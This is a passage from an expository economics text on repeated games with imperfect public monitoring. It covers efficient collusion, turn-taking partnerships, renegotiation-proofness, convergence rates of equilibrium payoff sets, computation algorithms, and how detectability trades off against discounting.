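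For example, suppose a firm that serves the whole market earns 3 if its costs are low and 1 if they are high, and the two are equally likely. The efficient total is 2.5, because at least one firm has low costs three quarters of the time. Half the time, both firms have the same costs, and total profit is the same whichever firm serves the market, so they can divide the market as they like. Giving every tie to firm 1 yields (1.75, 0.75), and giving every tie to firm 2 yields (0.75, 1.75). All the points on the line between these two are efficient.

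The firms can use this line to reward honesty. If they split ties equally, a high-cost firm that claims low costs gains 0.5 on average. They can deter this by giving a firm that reports high costs at least 0.5 more in future profit, at its rival's expense. This works even when firm 1 currently gets every tie. If 1 unit of future profit moves from firm 1 to firm 2 whenever firm 1 reports low costs and firm 2 reports high, neither gains by lying. This costs firm 1 an expected 0.25 and leaves it with 1.5. By symmetry, the test keeps at least the part of the line where each firm gets between 1 and 1.5, so patient firms can attain (1.25, 1.25) exactly.

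Athey and Bagwell prove their result for discrete costs. If costs varied continuously, exact ties would almost never occur, so the firms could not reallocate market share without losing efficiency. Prices need different treatment from reports because a false report looks like an honest one, while a price that does not match the firm's report is visible cheating. The firms can respond to such cheating with ordinary competition, a response that, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out, never occurs in equilibrium.

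The result also depends on costs changing often enough. In *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks*, Athey and Bagwell (2008) find that if each firm's costs never change and the cost distribution satisfies a certain condition, patient firms do best by charging the same price and sharing the market equally, regardless of which has lower costs. In an earlier draft, they report that with two cost levels, exact efficiency is possible if and only if the firms are patient relative to how long their costs persist.

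### Partners who get in each other's way

Some players can attain efficient payoffs with only one shared signal and no money. Van der Schaar and colleagues study games in which it is efficient for players to take turns, such as sharing a resource that only one person can use well at a time. One of their examples is a partnership in which two people working at once interfere with each other. With the following numbers, the calculation is short:

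| | Player 2: effort | Player 2: shirk |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: effort** | −1.1, −1.1 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: shirk** | 3, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |

A single signal is good with probability 0.9 if exactly one partner works, 0.5 if both do and 0.1 if neither does. The efficient payoffs lie on the line from (0,3) to (3,0), and the partners' payoffs stay on it as long as exactly one partner works in each period.

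Only the partner whose turn it is to work needs an incentive. If she shirks, she gains 0.8 today and reduces the chance of a good signal by 0.8. Her continuation payoff, in units of one period's payoff, must therefore be 1 higher after a good signal than after a bad one, and the other partner's must be 1 lower. The other partner prefers a bad signal, but he can make one more likely only by working. Working would lower his payoff today by 4.1 and raise his expected future payoff by only 0.4.

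At a partner's lowest payoff on this line, her continuation payoffs cannot fall further. She works, gets 0 today and gains 1 after a good signal, so her payoff is 0.9. The part of the line that passes the test therefore runs from (0.9, 2.1) to (2.1, 0.9).

The partners can achieve any point on this segment by having the one with the lower promised payoff work. If player 1 is promised v_1 and works, her continuation payoff is (v_1 + 0.1(1 − δ))/δ after a good signal and (v_1 − 0.9(1 − δ))/δ after a bad one. Her payoff after a bad signal never falls below 0.9. Her payoff after a good signal is largest when both partners are promised 1.5, and it stays at or below 2.1 if δ is at least 8/11 (about 0.73). At δ = 0.8, equal promised payoffs lead to continuation payoffs of (1.9, 1.1) after a good signal and (1.65, 1.35) after a bad one, and player 2 works next in both cases.

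Once δ reaches 8/11, more patience does not enlarge the set of efficient payoffs that the partners can attain. With a public draw, this threshold falls to 5/11, because the partners need strategies only for the two endpoints of the surviving piece of the frontier and can reach the points in between by lottery.

Van der Schaar and colleagues prove that in every two-player game in their class where both signals can always occur, either the players can never attain any efficient payoff, or the set of efficient payoffs they can attain stops growing once the discount factor passes some threshold below 1. In the partnership, no efficient payoff is attainable if the payoff from shirking together is too high. If each partner gets y when both shirk and the other numbers are unchanged, an attainable efficient payoff must give each partner at least 1.125y. This is impossible if y exceeds 4/3, because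 the two partners' efficient payoffs total only 3.

Their theorem for more players assumes that each player has a unique favourite action profile, and that every other pure profile has a lower weighted total than the favourites. Any profitable deviation from someone else's favourite must also make the bad signal more likely. A target in the interior of the flat piece is then attainable under four conditions:

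- The rewards that stop players from deviating for an immediate gain do not tempt them into costly actions that merely improve the signal.
- The player whose favourite profile is in use, who gains when the others lose, does not profit from causing bad signals.
- The target gives each player more than a floor, which corresponds to 0.9 in the partnership.
- The discount factor is at least a threshold, the same for every such target, that follows from the players' floors, their payoffs and the signal probabilities.

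If either of the first two conditions fails, no payoff in the interior of the flat piece is attainable at any δ. The floor is not always necessary. *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame, 2013) gives a three-player example in which the favourite profiles give payoffs of (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 1). The paper's conditions would require each player to get more than 0.5, but the payoffs add up to only 1.5, so no payoff vector can meet them. The test of Fudenberg and colleagues shows that sufficiently patient players can still attain (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but not how patient they must be.

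Better information can also enlarge the set of attainable payoffs. In a repeated contest from the same paper, effort by several players reduces the chance that anyone wins, so it is efficient for one player to compete at a time. The organiser can announce only whether somebody won, or also name the winner. If she names the winner and a player wins out of turn, the others know he deviated and can punish him harshly without the risk of punishing someone who was only unlucky. In the two-player case, naming the winner always enlarges the set of efficient equilibrium payoffs, and for some strengths of interference between the players, efficient equilibria exist only if the organiser names the winner.

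### Whether the players would agree to a fresh start

A PPE must withstand deviations by single players, but not joint changes of plan. In tolerant grim trigger, both partners get 0 once permanent shirking begins, so they would both gain by agreeing to ignore the bad signal and start again. But if they expected to do this, they would have less reason to work in the first place. Theorists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if players never have a reason to abandon it together, although they define this in several ways.

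Keeping continuation payoffs always on the Pareto frontier is an especially demanding standard for an equilibrium. It means that after any history, no feasible alternative is better for everyone, so someone will always object to a change. Fudenberg and colleagues note that such equilibria are strongly renegotiation-proof in the sense Farrell and Maskin defined in 1989. The turn-taking partners' continuation payoffs stay on the frontier. After a bad signal, the partner who worked would rather continue as if the signal had been good, but the other would lose. No equilibrium of version B stays on the frontier, since none has a payoff there even at the start.

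Exact efficiency at the start is not enough to meet this standard. Partners who pay each other in money get exactly (2,2), but if one of them refused to pay, both would want to cancel the permanent shirking that is supposed to follow. They can replace it with a punishment that benefits the other partner. The player who refused works for one period while her partner shirks, and she still owes 2.5 if her signal is bad. If she pays whatever she owes, they both go back to working. Otherwise, the punishment starts again. During the punishment period, she expects −1.25 instead of 2, and her partner expects 3.25. She is therefore willing to pay if 3.25δ is at least 2.5, which requires δ to be at least 10/13, or about 0.77.

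Her partner would now refuse to skip the punishment and return to (2,2). The period of punishment still wastes 2 in total, so both would gain if they could work and she paid him money instead. The threat has to involve some waste. If the partners were sure to remain efficient after every history, both would always be expected to work, and a player could get at least 3 in every period by never working or paying.

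## Equilibrium payoffs at a fixed discount factor

E(δ) lies inside M at every discount factor, but there is usually no formula for it. Wolitzky notes that theorists can sometimes describe it at a particular δ by hand but more often need a computer. Without one, they can usually only bound E(δ) by showing that no equilibrium attains certain payoffs and constructing equilibria that attain others.

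In version B with a public draw, each player's equilibrium payoff lies between 0 and 8/3. A player works only if her continuation payoffs differ by at least 2.5(1 − δ)/δ. This exceeds 8/3 if δ is below about 0.48, so (0,0) is then the only equilibrium payoff vector. Once δ reaches about 0.65, there is an equilibrium in which both partners work until the first bad signal about either of them and then shirk forever, which gives each 1.47 at that δ. Somewhere between 0.48 and 0.65, E(δ) therefore jumps from a single point to a set in which some player's payoff varies by at least 1.3.

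At δ = 5/6, the partners can also work or shirk according to each other's last signal, which gives the four payoff vectors whose entries are each 1.75 or 1.25. The convex hull of these vectors and (0,0) has about a sixth of the area of V*. E(5/6) contains this hull and lies inside V*, but these arguments don't determine how much of the rest of V* it fills.

### Why patience adds payoffs

If E(δ) is convex, every payoff vector in it is also an equilibrium payoff for more patient players. To prove this, take δ′ > δ and any v in E(δ). Some profile α and continuation payoffs w(y) in E(δ) decompose v at δ. The same profile decomposes v at δ′ with continuation payoffs w′(y) = v + κ(w(y) − v), where κ = δ(1 − δ′) / (δ′(1 − δ)). Since δ′ > δ, κ is between 0 and 1, so w′(y) lies on the line segment from v to w(y). Both ends of the segment are in E(δ), so by convexity w′(y) is too. E(δ) is therefore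 self-generating at δ′, and since it is also bounded, E(δ) ⊂ E(δ′).

A public draw makes E(δ) convex, and the proof then applies to each payoff vector the draw can select. In version B, raising δ from 5/6 to 0.9 gives κ = 5/9. If a bad signal would have lowered a player's expected payoff from 1.75 to 1.25 at δ = 5/6, it needs to lower it only to about 1.47 at δ = 0.9. The partners can arrange this with a public draw that selects 1.25 with probability 5/9 and 1.75 otherwise.

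The result is about payoffs. Particular strategies may not survive an increase in δ, and the partners' original rules, without the draw, do not.

The proof also works for any bounded convex set that is self-generating at δ, whether or not E(δ) is convex. The balls in the proof of the folk theorem are bounded and convex, so once a ball is self-generating at some δ, its payoffs remain equilibrium payoffs at every higher discount factor.

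### Without a public draw

Without public randomization, the set of equilibrium payoffs may not be convex, even if players observe one another's actions. Yamamoto (2010), in *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games*, gives an example in which the set of subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs is not convex, however close δ is to 1. In the same example, the set of pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs is not monotone in δ, so a payoff in the set at one δ may not be in it at a higher δ.

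Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, explain that without a public randomization device, players reach an average payoff by following a sequence of action profiles. Partway through the sequence, a player's continuation payoff may fall below her minimax payoff, and she would then deviate.

A similar loss can occur when punishments become milder. Berg shows in *Extremal Pure Strategies and Monotonicity in Repeated Games* that the lowest pure-strategy equilibrium payoff can rise as players become more patient. The harshest available punishment may then be too mild to support a path of play that it used to support. In Berg's numerical example, two players each choose L, M or H, and the lowest payoff is not monotone in δ between 0.29 and 0.31.

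When the discount factor δ is at least 8/15 (about 0.53), the lowest equilibrium payoff in that example is exactly the minimax payoff of 0. The punished player chooses L and gets 0 forever, while the punisher chooses H and gets 7. The punisher could get 15 once by switching to M, but would then become the punished player. The punisher is willing to continue if 7 ≥ 15(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 8/15.

These examples do not contradict the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, prove it for observed actions without a public draw. Any given payoff vector strictly above the minimax payoffs is in E(δ) once δ is close enough to 1, so no such vector can remain in a hole in E(δ) as δ approaches 1. Their argument gives no usable value for how close δ must be. Dasgupta and Ghosh keep all continuation payoffs in a small ball around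 the target, which lets them compute a sufficient δ from a simple optimisation problem. They point out that repetition is a much more plausible explanation for cooperation if it requires a δ of 0.7 than if it requires 0.9999.

### How fast the gap closes

Even when E(δ) cannot be computed exactly, one can study how quickly it approaches its limit. In *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, Hörner and Takahashi (2016) measure the gap between V* and E(δ) as the distance from E(δ) to the farthest payoff vector in V*. They assume that V* has full dimension. For noisy signals, they also assume that every pure profile has pairwise full rank and that each player has a minimax profile with individual full rank for the others.

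| Payoffs to approach | Observed actions | Noisy public signals |
|---|---|---|
| All of V*, in the slowest games | √(1 − δ) | (1 − δ)^(1/4) |
| All of V*, with the partnership's payoff table | 0 | (1 − δ)^(1/3) |
| Only payoffs strictly above minimax | 0 | √(1 − δ) |

An entry of 0 means that sufficiently patient players obtain the payoffs exactly. The other entries give the gap up to a constant that depends on the game. In each case, Hörner and Takahashi prove that the gap is at most of the stated order in every game and exactly of that order in some. For noisy signals, the bottom row also excludes payoff vectors that give some player her highest stage-game payoff, unless she strictly prefers her own action at every action profile that yields that payoff.

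With observed actions, the gap is at most of order 1 − δ for almost all payoff tables, so the square-root rate is exceptional. Hörner and Takahashi do not know whether the cube-root rate is typical with noisy signals, although their proof suggests that it persists under small changes in the partnership's payoffs.

### A victim whom nobody can push below zero

The square root for observed actions comes from the following game, in which player 1 chooses U or D.

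| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both minimax payoffs are 0, and V* is the triangle with corners (0,0), (1/2,0) and (1,1). The players have to choose D and R much of the time to get payoffs close to (0,0). Player 1 could then switch to U and gain 1 in that period, which is 1 − δ in average payoff.

Suppose player 2 responds by playing L for T periods. Player 1 gets 0 in those periods, so the punishment lowers his payoff by (1 − δᵀ)v_1, where v_1 is the payoff he was expecting. This loss is very small if v_1 is small, and no action profile gives him less than 0. The punishment deters him only if (1 − δᵀ)v_1 ≥ 1 − δ.

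Player 2 loses 1 in every period of punishment and must recover that loss afterwards, which requires δᵀv_2 ≥ 1 − δᵀ. Player 2's payoff never exceeds player 1's in this game, so δᵀv_1 ≥ 1 − δᵀ. Multiplying the two inequalities for v_1 and cancelling 1 − δᵀ gives δᵀv_1² ≥ 1 − δ, so v_1 is at least √(1 − δ). Hörner and Takahashi's full proof also covers other kinds of punishment.

### Where noise slows things down

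With noisy signals, players carry out punishments even when nobody has deviated, and the shape of E(δ) limits how far they can reduce the resulting loss in payoffs. Hörner and Takahashi illustrate this with the partnership's payoff table. Let d be the distance from (2,2) to the nearest equilibrium payoff vector b.

Suppose the partners deliver b by working today, which gives them (2,2). By promise keeping, their average continuation payoff lies below b by about d(1 − δ). If every signal can occur, no single continuation payoff can lie much deeper than that. Incentives require the continuation payoffs to differ sideways by an amount of order 1 − δ. But E(δ) has to turn V's corner within a distance of order d, so near b its boundary curves like a circle whose radius is also of order d. At a depth of d(1 − δ), this circle leaves sideways room of order

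√(d × d(1 − δ)) = d√(1 − δ).

The required moves fit only if d√(1 − δ) is at least of order 1 − δ, so d must be at least of order √(1 − δ).

The corner at (8/3, 0) is harder to approach. Player 2 works there while player 1 shirks, so she is the one who needs an incentive, and her payoff is close to her minimax payoff of 0. The lower edge of E(δ) starts at (0,0) and rises by only about d before it turns upward near this corner, so its slope is of order d. Moving along the edge therefore changes player 2's payoff by only about d times the distance moved.

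The partners benefit at this corner because today's payoffs of (3,−1) lie a fixed distance beyond it. The continuation payoffs can therefore lie at a depth of order 1 − δ, which leaves them room of order √(d(1 − δ)) to move sideways. Only a share d of that movement affects player 2, so there is enough room to provide incentives if d√(d(1 − δ)) is at least of order 1 − δ. This holds when d is at least of order (1 − δ)^(1/3).

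The players face both problems near (0,0) in the game with U and D. No profile gives player 1 less than 0, so the continuation payoffs are again only d(1 − δ) deep, and only a share d of any sideways movement affects him. The incentives then require d × d√(1 − δ) to be at least of order 1 − δ, so d must be at least of order (1 − δ)^(1/4).

A product structure does not improve any of these exponents. In version B, the best equal payoff approaches 2 at the square-root rate, and E(δ) as a whole approaches V* at the cube-root rate. Private strategies add no payoffs in this version, so Hörner and Takahashi's results for version B hold for every Nash equilibrium.

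Players lose less from missing information than from misleading information. Suppose they see the whole action profile with probability q and otherwise see nothing, in which case they can leave the promised payoff v unchanged. They can then obtain every payoff vector that is obtainable when actions are always observed and the discount factor is only δq/(1 − δ + δq). With δ = 0.98 and q = 1/4, this lower discount factor is about 0.92. Hörner and Takahashi conclude that such monitoring preserves the faster convergence rates for observed actions and changes only the constants.

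### How much patience halves the gap

The exponents determine how much more patient players must be to reduce the gap by a given proportion. The last two columns below start from δ = 0.98.

| Gap proportional to | To halve it, divide 1 − δ by | δ for half the gap | δ for a tenth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − δ | 2 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| √(1 − δ) | 4 | 0.995 | 0.9998 |
| (1 − δ)^(1/3) | 8 | 0.9975 | 0.99998 |
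| (1 − δ)^(1/4) | 16 | 0.99875 | 0.999998 |

Hörner and Takahashi chose δ = 0.98 because macroeconomists often use a discount rate of 2%. The square root of 0.02 is about 0.14 and the fourth root about 0.38. To estimate the gap, each number has to be multiplied by an unknown constant, and Hörner and Takahashi leave open how to bound that constant from the payoffs and signals. The comparison still shows that the limit set can be a poor guide to behaviour at discount factors that economists regard as high.

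Simple strategies can achieve the square-root rate. *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate* (Kawahara, 2019) studies two people who exchange favours. In each period, at most one of them receives a good, and only the receiver knows it. She can consume it for a payoff of 1 or give it to her partner, who values it at more than 1. Under a chip strategy, the partner hands over a chip for each favour, and a player who holds all the chips stops giving.

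More chips make this inefficient outcome rarer, but they also give a player who holds nearly all of them less reason to earn another, since she won't run out for a long time. With n chips each, it takes on the order of n² periods for all the chips to end up on one side by chance, while players with discount factor δ look ahead about 1/(1 − δ) periods. Kawahara finds that the number of chips can grow in proportion to 1/√(1 − δ), and that the efficiency loss then shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ). No PPE of this game converges faster, though more elaborate ways of tracking favours can raise payoffs at a given δ.

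### Whether hiding the signals would help

Hörner and Takahashi's argument relies on continuation payoffs that all players can compute from the public signals. They suggested that private strategies might converge faster in games without a product structure. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, settle the question for efficient payoffs strictly above minimax. They compare PPE with equilibria of a game they call "blind", in which the players see only a mediator's advice and not the signals. Any bound on payoffs in the blind game also applies to private strategies in the original game.

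They find that if the stage game is finite, every signal can occur, and players can identify deviators, then the loss in the blind game also shrinks like √(1 − δ), apart from a logarithmic factor. Hiding the signals can reduce the loss by at most a factor of order √(−ln(1 − δ)). That expression grows from about 2 at δ = 0.98 to about 3 at δ = 0.9999, while √(1 − δ) falls by a factor of 14.

To see why the gain is so small, suppose the mediator waits about 1/(1 − δ) periods and then punishes a player only if her number of good signals is at least z standard deviations below what he would expect from someone who always worked. A long review is more accurate than a single signal, but each period's signal determines whether she is punished only with probability of order φ(z)√(1 − δ), where φ is the standard normal density. To deter shirking in a single period, this probability must be at least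 of order 1 − δ, so φ(z) must be at least of order √(1 − δ).

The probability of punishing a player who always worked is about φ(z)/z. With the strictest z that still deters shirking, this is of order √(1 − δ)/√(−ln(1 − δ)). The mediator makes fewer mistakes by pooling signals, but the punishment has to be larger, and the players can transfer less of it to one another, so more of it is destroyed.

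Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that the logarithmic gain can occur under a product structure. In their example, both players get 2 if they cooperate, and only player 1 is tempted to deviate. Each player has a separate signal that is good half the time if she cooperates and a quarter of the time if she does not. A review of this kind achieves the faster rate. This is consistent with the result that private strategies add nothing under a product structure, because in that result the players themselves see the signals.

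If players have a continuum of actions and the Pareto frontier is smoothly curved, small transfers along it waste almost nothing. The loss is of order 1 − δ in both the public and the blind game, so withholding feedback changes it by at most a constant factor. Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast this with earlier studies that found large gains from withholding feedback. In those settings, players using public strategies could not transfer future payoffs to one another, as in version A of the partnership when both have to work.

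### Computing E(δ)

For a specific game, one can start with V or V* and apply B repeatedly until the set almost stops shrinking. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* makes this practical with three restrictions. Players use pure strategies, so the computer checks only finitely many action profiles. They observe a public random draw, so every set is convex and its corners describe it completely. There are two players, so the sets are polygons.

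In each round, the program takes each action profile and finds the continuation payoffs in the current polygon that satisfy the incentive constraints. It combines these with the payoffs from today's play, then takes the convex hull of the results for all profiles. The number of corners can grow exponentially from round to round, so the program has an option to remove those that make little difference to the polygon's shape. It handles up to three actions per player and runs efficiently with up to four signals.

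One example uses the partnership's payoff table with a single shared signal, which is good with probability 2/3 if both partners work, 1/2 if one does and 1/4 if neither does. At δ = 0.9, the program took about 64 hours to run 17 rounds without smoothing. With smoothing, it met its stopping rule after 44 rounds, in about 10 minutes. At δ = 0.8 or below, only the static equilibrium payoff of (0,0) remains.

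We can check this example with the score program. Deterring either partner from shirking when both work would reduce each one's expected payoff by (1/3)/(2/3 − 1/2) = 2 per period, which is everything they earn from working together. The highest total in the score program with pure strategies is therefore 2, from having one partner work at a time.

Without smoothing, the program's set after finitely many rounds contains every pure-strategy PPE payoff, but it may also contain payoffs that do not arise in any equilibrium. Smoothing shrinks the convex polygon by removing corners, so the smoothed set may omit some pure-strategy PPE payoffs. With or without smoothing, the set may omit payoffs from mixed-strategy equilibria.

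For observed actions, Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin's method also uses a public draw and approximates the payoff set from both inside and outside, with error bounds. For noisy public signals, Goldlücke and Kranz's method computes the full set of PPE payoffs if players can make observable payments to each other.

The algorithm's other example has a product structure. Two firms each choose low, medium or high output. A firm's component of the signal is good with probability 1 after low output, 1/2 after medium and 0 after high. Medium output therefore produces the same signal distribution as an even mixture of low and high output, so individual full rank fails. Even so, at δ = 0.9 the algorithm stops after 23 iterations with a set that covers nearly all of V*. At δ = 1/2 or below, only the static equilibrium payoffs of (10, 4) remain.

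Since the program approaches E(δ) from outside, its output does not prove that the firms can get any particular payoff. For the efficient payoffs of (16, 9), which both firms' low output gives, one can prove this by hand. The firms choose low output until the first bad signal and play the static equilibrium for ever after it. Firm 1 could get 21 once by choosing medium output, but would then see a bad signal half the time, so it is willing to continue if

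16 ≥ 21(1 − δ) + δ(0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10),

which requires δ to be at least 0.625. The same calculation for firm 2, which could get 13 instead of 9, gives about 0.615. Bad signals never occur while both firms keep output low, so at δ = 0.9 they obtain (16, 9) exactly.

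## Patience and the quality of monitoring

The folk theorem holds the quality of the signal fixed while δ rises towards 1. In practice, patience and signal quality often change together. Partners who review their results every day instead of every month discount less from one review to the next, but they learn less between reviews. As a group grows, the market price carries less information about each member. Whether players can cooperate in these cases depends on how fast the signal weakens compared with how fast δ rises.

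### More informative signals

Suppose a clerk in version A reverses each signal with probability 0.1 before the partners see it. The chance of a good signal becomes 0.82 if both work and 0.5 if one shirks. The best strongly symmetric payoff falls from 1.75 to 2 − 0.18/0.32, or about 1.44. The signal the partners see is a garbling of the original, meaning that someone could produce it from the original without knowing what the players did.

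Kandori proved in 1992 that garbling the signal never adds PPE payoffs if the players can observe a public random draw. Wolitzky gives a short proof. Suppose certain continuation payoffs support equilibrium play under the garbled signal. If the players see the original signal y instead, they can be promised the average of the continuation payoffs they would have received after the garbled signals that y could produce. Each action then leads to the same expected continuation payoffs as before, so incentives and payoffs don't change. These averages are in the set of PPE payoffs under the garbled signal because the public draw makes that set convex. The set is therefore self-generating under the original signal.

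Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way. Suppose an inspector visits the partners in one period out of ten, at random, and otherwise they learn nothing. Her report is good with probability 0.99 if both work and 0.5 if one shirks. Neither this signal nor version A's is a garbling of the other. The best strongly symmetric payoff is 1.98 with the inspector and 1.75 with version A's signal, but sustaining any symmetric effort requires a δ of at least 0.91 with the inspector, compared with 0.59 under version A. More patient partners therefore prefer the rare, accurate report, while less patient ones prefer the frequent, noisy signal. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) compares signals for very patient players using a different ordering, weighted garbling, and illustrates it with a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

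### Shorter periods

When players observe one another's actions, shortening the period has the same effect as lowering the interest rate, since both raise δ. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that the effects differ when monitoring is imperfect. A lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier. But when the interest rate is already low, holding actions fixed for a shorter time or reporting accumulated information sooner makes cooperation harder.

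Wolitzky adapts their model to the partnership's payoff table. The partners act every Δ units of time and discount at rate r, so δ = e^(−rΔ). Bad news, such as a customer complaint, arrives at rate β if both work and at a higher rate μ otherwise. At the end of each period, the partners learn whether any bad news arrived. A good signal means that none did, so its probability is p = e^(−βΔ) if both work and q = e^(−μΔ) if one shirks.

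Tolerant grim trigger works if δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1. For short periods, the left-hand side is approximately

1 + (2μ − 3β − r)Δ,

so the partners can sustain effort if r < 2μ − 3β. Their best strongly symmetric payoff, 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), then approaches

2 − β/(μ − β)

as Δ goes to zero. If complaints arrive at a rate of 0.1 a month when both work and 0.5 a month otherwise, the limit is 1.75, and r must be below 0.7 a month.

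Longer periods can help in the same example. Suppose the partners fix their actions for ten months, count the complaints and consider punishment only if there are at least four. If both work, they expect one complaint and see four or more with probability 0.019. If one shirks, they expect five and see four or more with probability 0.735. The loss from mistaken punishment is then 0.019/(0.735 − 0.019), or 0.03, so each partner gets 1.97. Achieving this payoff requires an interest rate of at most about 0.09 a month. At higher rates, punishment based on a ten-month complaint count cannot deter shirking, but punishment based on shorter periods still can.

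Suppose instead that the partners observe good news, with successes arriving at a rate of 0.5 a month if both work and 0.1 a month otherwise. When periods are short, almost every period passes without a success whatever the partners do, so the lack of one is almost no evidence of shirking. A success is evidence of effort, so punishing the partners after one would encourage shirking. If they are already getting the best symmetric payoff, they also can't both be rewarded after a success. With these rates, no strongly symmetric equilibrium gives them a payoff above 0 if periods are shorter than about a month, however patient they are.

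This problem is solved when good news arrives separately about each partner, because one partner's reward can then be taken from the other's payoff. If a partner's own successes arrive at a rate of 0.5 a month when she works and 0.1 when she shirks, each success has to raise her future payoff by about 2.5r. This amount does not grow as periods get shorter.

### Noisy prices and cartels

Some signals, such as an average price, change a little all the time instead of arriving as news. In Wolitzky's version of the partnership, the signal is normally distributed with variance 1/Δ. Its mean is 1 if both partners work and 0 otherwise. Under the best symmetric scheme, punishment is possible only if the signal falls below a cutoff.

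A strict cutoff rarely punishes partners who are working, but one partner's shirking also rarely triggers punishment. As periods get shorter, the cutoff must be stricter to keep mistaken punishments from using up all the gains from cooperation. The chance that shirking triggers punishment then falls much faster than the discounting between periods. For any fixed r, no strongly symmetric equilibrium gives a positive payoff once periods are short enough. With the partnership's payoffs and the best cutoff, effort requires r to be at most about 0.42 if the partners act once per unit of time, 0.36 if they act ten times and 0.00014 if they act a hundred times.

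Sannikov and Skrzypacz found the same problem in a 2007 study of two firms that choose how much to produce and see a noisy market price. As the firms adjust output more and more often, no PPE lets them earn more than in ordinary one-period competition. Asymmetric punishments don't help because the firms cannot tell from the price which of them overproduced. According to Wolitzky, Rahman showed in 2014 that such firms can collude if their strategies need not be public.

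### How detectable a deviation is

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, replace these separate cases with one comparison between the discount rate, 1 − δ, and the detectability of deviations. They measure detectability by the χ²-divergence. If the players are supposed to choose a and one player's deviation leads to a′ instead, it is

χ² = Σ_y (π(y|a) − π(y|a′))² / π(y|a).

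Dividing by π(y|a) gives more weight to changes in the probability of signals that are rare when everyone follows the plan. In version B, the partner's signal drops out, and the detectability of shirking is

(p − q)² / (p(1 − p)) = 0.16/0.09, or about 1.78.

In this game, the inverse of detectability is the number of periods it takes for permanent shirking to lower the expected number of good signals by one standard deviation. Suppose a player's signal is good with probability 0.51 if she works and 0.49 if she shirks. Detectability is then about 0.0016, and its inverse is about 625. Over 625 periods, permanent shirking lowers the expected number of good signals by 12.5, which is also about the standard deviation of that number for a player who always works.

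The χ²-divergence also determines how much continuation payoffs have to vary. Among all continuation payoffs that deter a deviation with a one-period gain g, the smallest possible variance is

(1/χ²) × ((1 − δ)g/δ)².

At δ = 0.9 in version B, this gives a standard deviation of 0.083. The payoff difference of 0.28 used earlier produces this standard deviation when bad signals occur one time in ten.

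### A limit on incentives

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in every Nash equilibrium, for every player and every possible rule for deviating,

gain ≤ √( [δ/(1 − δ)] × detectability × payoff variance ).

All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with each period weighted as it is in the average payoff. The payoff variance measures how much the player's stage-game payoff varies around its average across periods and chance events.

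1. *Incentives create uncertainty.* To deter a deviation today, the player's continuation payoff has to vary with today's signal by at least the minimum amount given above.

2. *Payoffs have to deliver it.* Every period adds new variation to the player's future payoffs. Promises can pass this variation on to later periods, but discounting means that it has to grow when they do. Payoffs are bounded, so it cannot grow forever, and the player's actual stage-game payoffs eventually have to vary enough to match what was promised.

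3. *Average over periods.* A convexity argument turns the resulting sum over periods into the single inequality.

Earlier bounds limited incentives after each history separately and grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), while this bound grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ). It allows strong incentives after particular histories, because future play can depend heavily on what happens in a few chosen periods, but incentives in other periods must then be weaker.

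The bound holds even in the blind game, so it applies however the players share the information, including with private monitoring and private strategies.

Take the partnership with the weak separate signals, 0.51 and 0.49. A player who works in a fraction e of periods could gain e by always shirking instead, and the detectability of doing so is 0.0016e. The bound therefore requires

e ≤ [0.0016δ/(1 − δ)] × payoff variance.

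The variance cannot exceed 4, because payoffs range from −1 to 3. It must also be small if the partners are close to efficiency. If they average 2 − ε, their two variances sum to at most 10ε. Together, these bounds give the following limits.

| δ | Periods players look ahead, 1/(1 − δ) | Detectability divided by 1 − δ | Limit on the partners' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.12 |
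| 0.98 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.88 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 16 | 1.99 |

Partners with δ = 0.98 would ordinarily count as patient, but they look ahead only 50 periods, and gathering even weak evidence of shirking takes about 625 periods. If they met half as often and each signal carried twice the information, the ratio in the third column would barely change. The table gives upper limits, which the partners may not be able to reach.

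More generally, if detectability is small enough relative to 1 − δ, average play in every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is an ε-correlated equilibrium of the stage game. This means that if a mediator drew action profiles with the same frequencies and privately told each player her own action, no player could gain more than ε on average by disobeying. The threshold for the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ depends on the stage game and ε, but not on the signal.

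### The matching folk theorem

If the ratio is large, Sugaya and Wolitzky obtain a folk theorem for games with a product structure. Consider the feasible payoff vectors that give every player at least as much as some average of static Nash payoffs, and suppose that this set has full dimension. For any margin ε, there is a number k such that every vector in the set more than ε from its boundary is a PPE payoff vector if two conditions hold:

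- The detectability of every deviation that never uses the prescribed action is more than k times 1 − δ.
- Every signal has a probability of more than k times 1 − δ under every action profile.

The same k works for all signals that meet these conditions, whereas the δ̄ in the 1994 theorem may depend on the signal.

The second condition rules out signals that are informative but too rare. Suppose an alarm goes off with probability 0.001 if a partner shirks and 0.000001 if she works. The detectability of shirking is then about 1, which is 100 times the discount rate at δ = 0.99. But shirking triggers the alarm so rarely that, to deter it, her continuation payoff would have to fall by about 10 when it goes off, and feasible payoffs span only 4.

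The proof again uses a ball around the target payoff. Near the ball's surface, continuation payoffs can move tangentially by a distance of order √(1 − δ) and stay inside the ball. Their standard deviation is of order (1 − δ)/√χ², which is small compared with that distance exactly when χ² is large compared with 1 − δ. Some signals may still lead to large moves, but these are rare enough that little payoff is lost on average.

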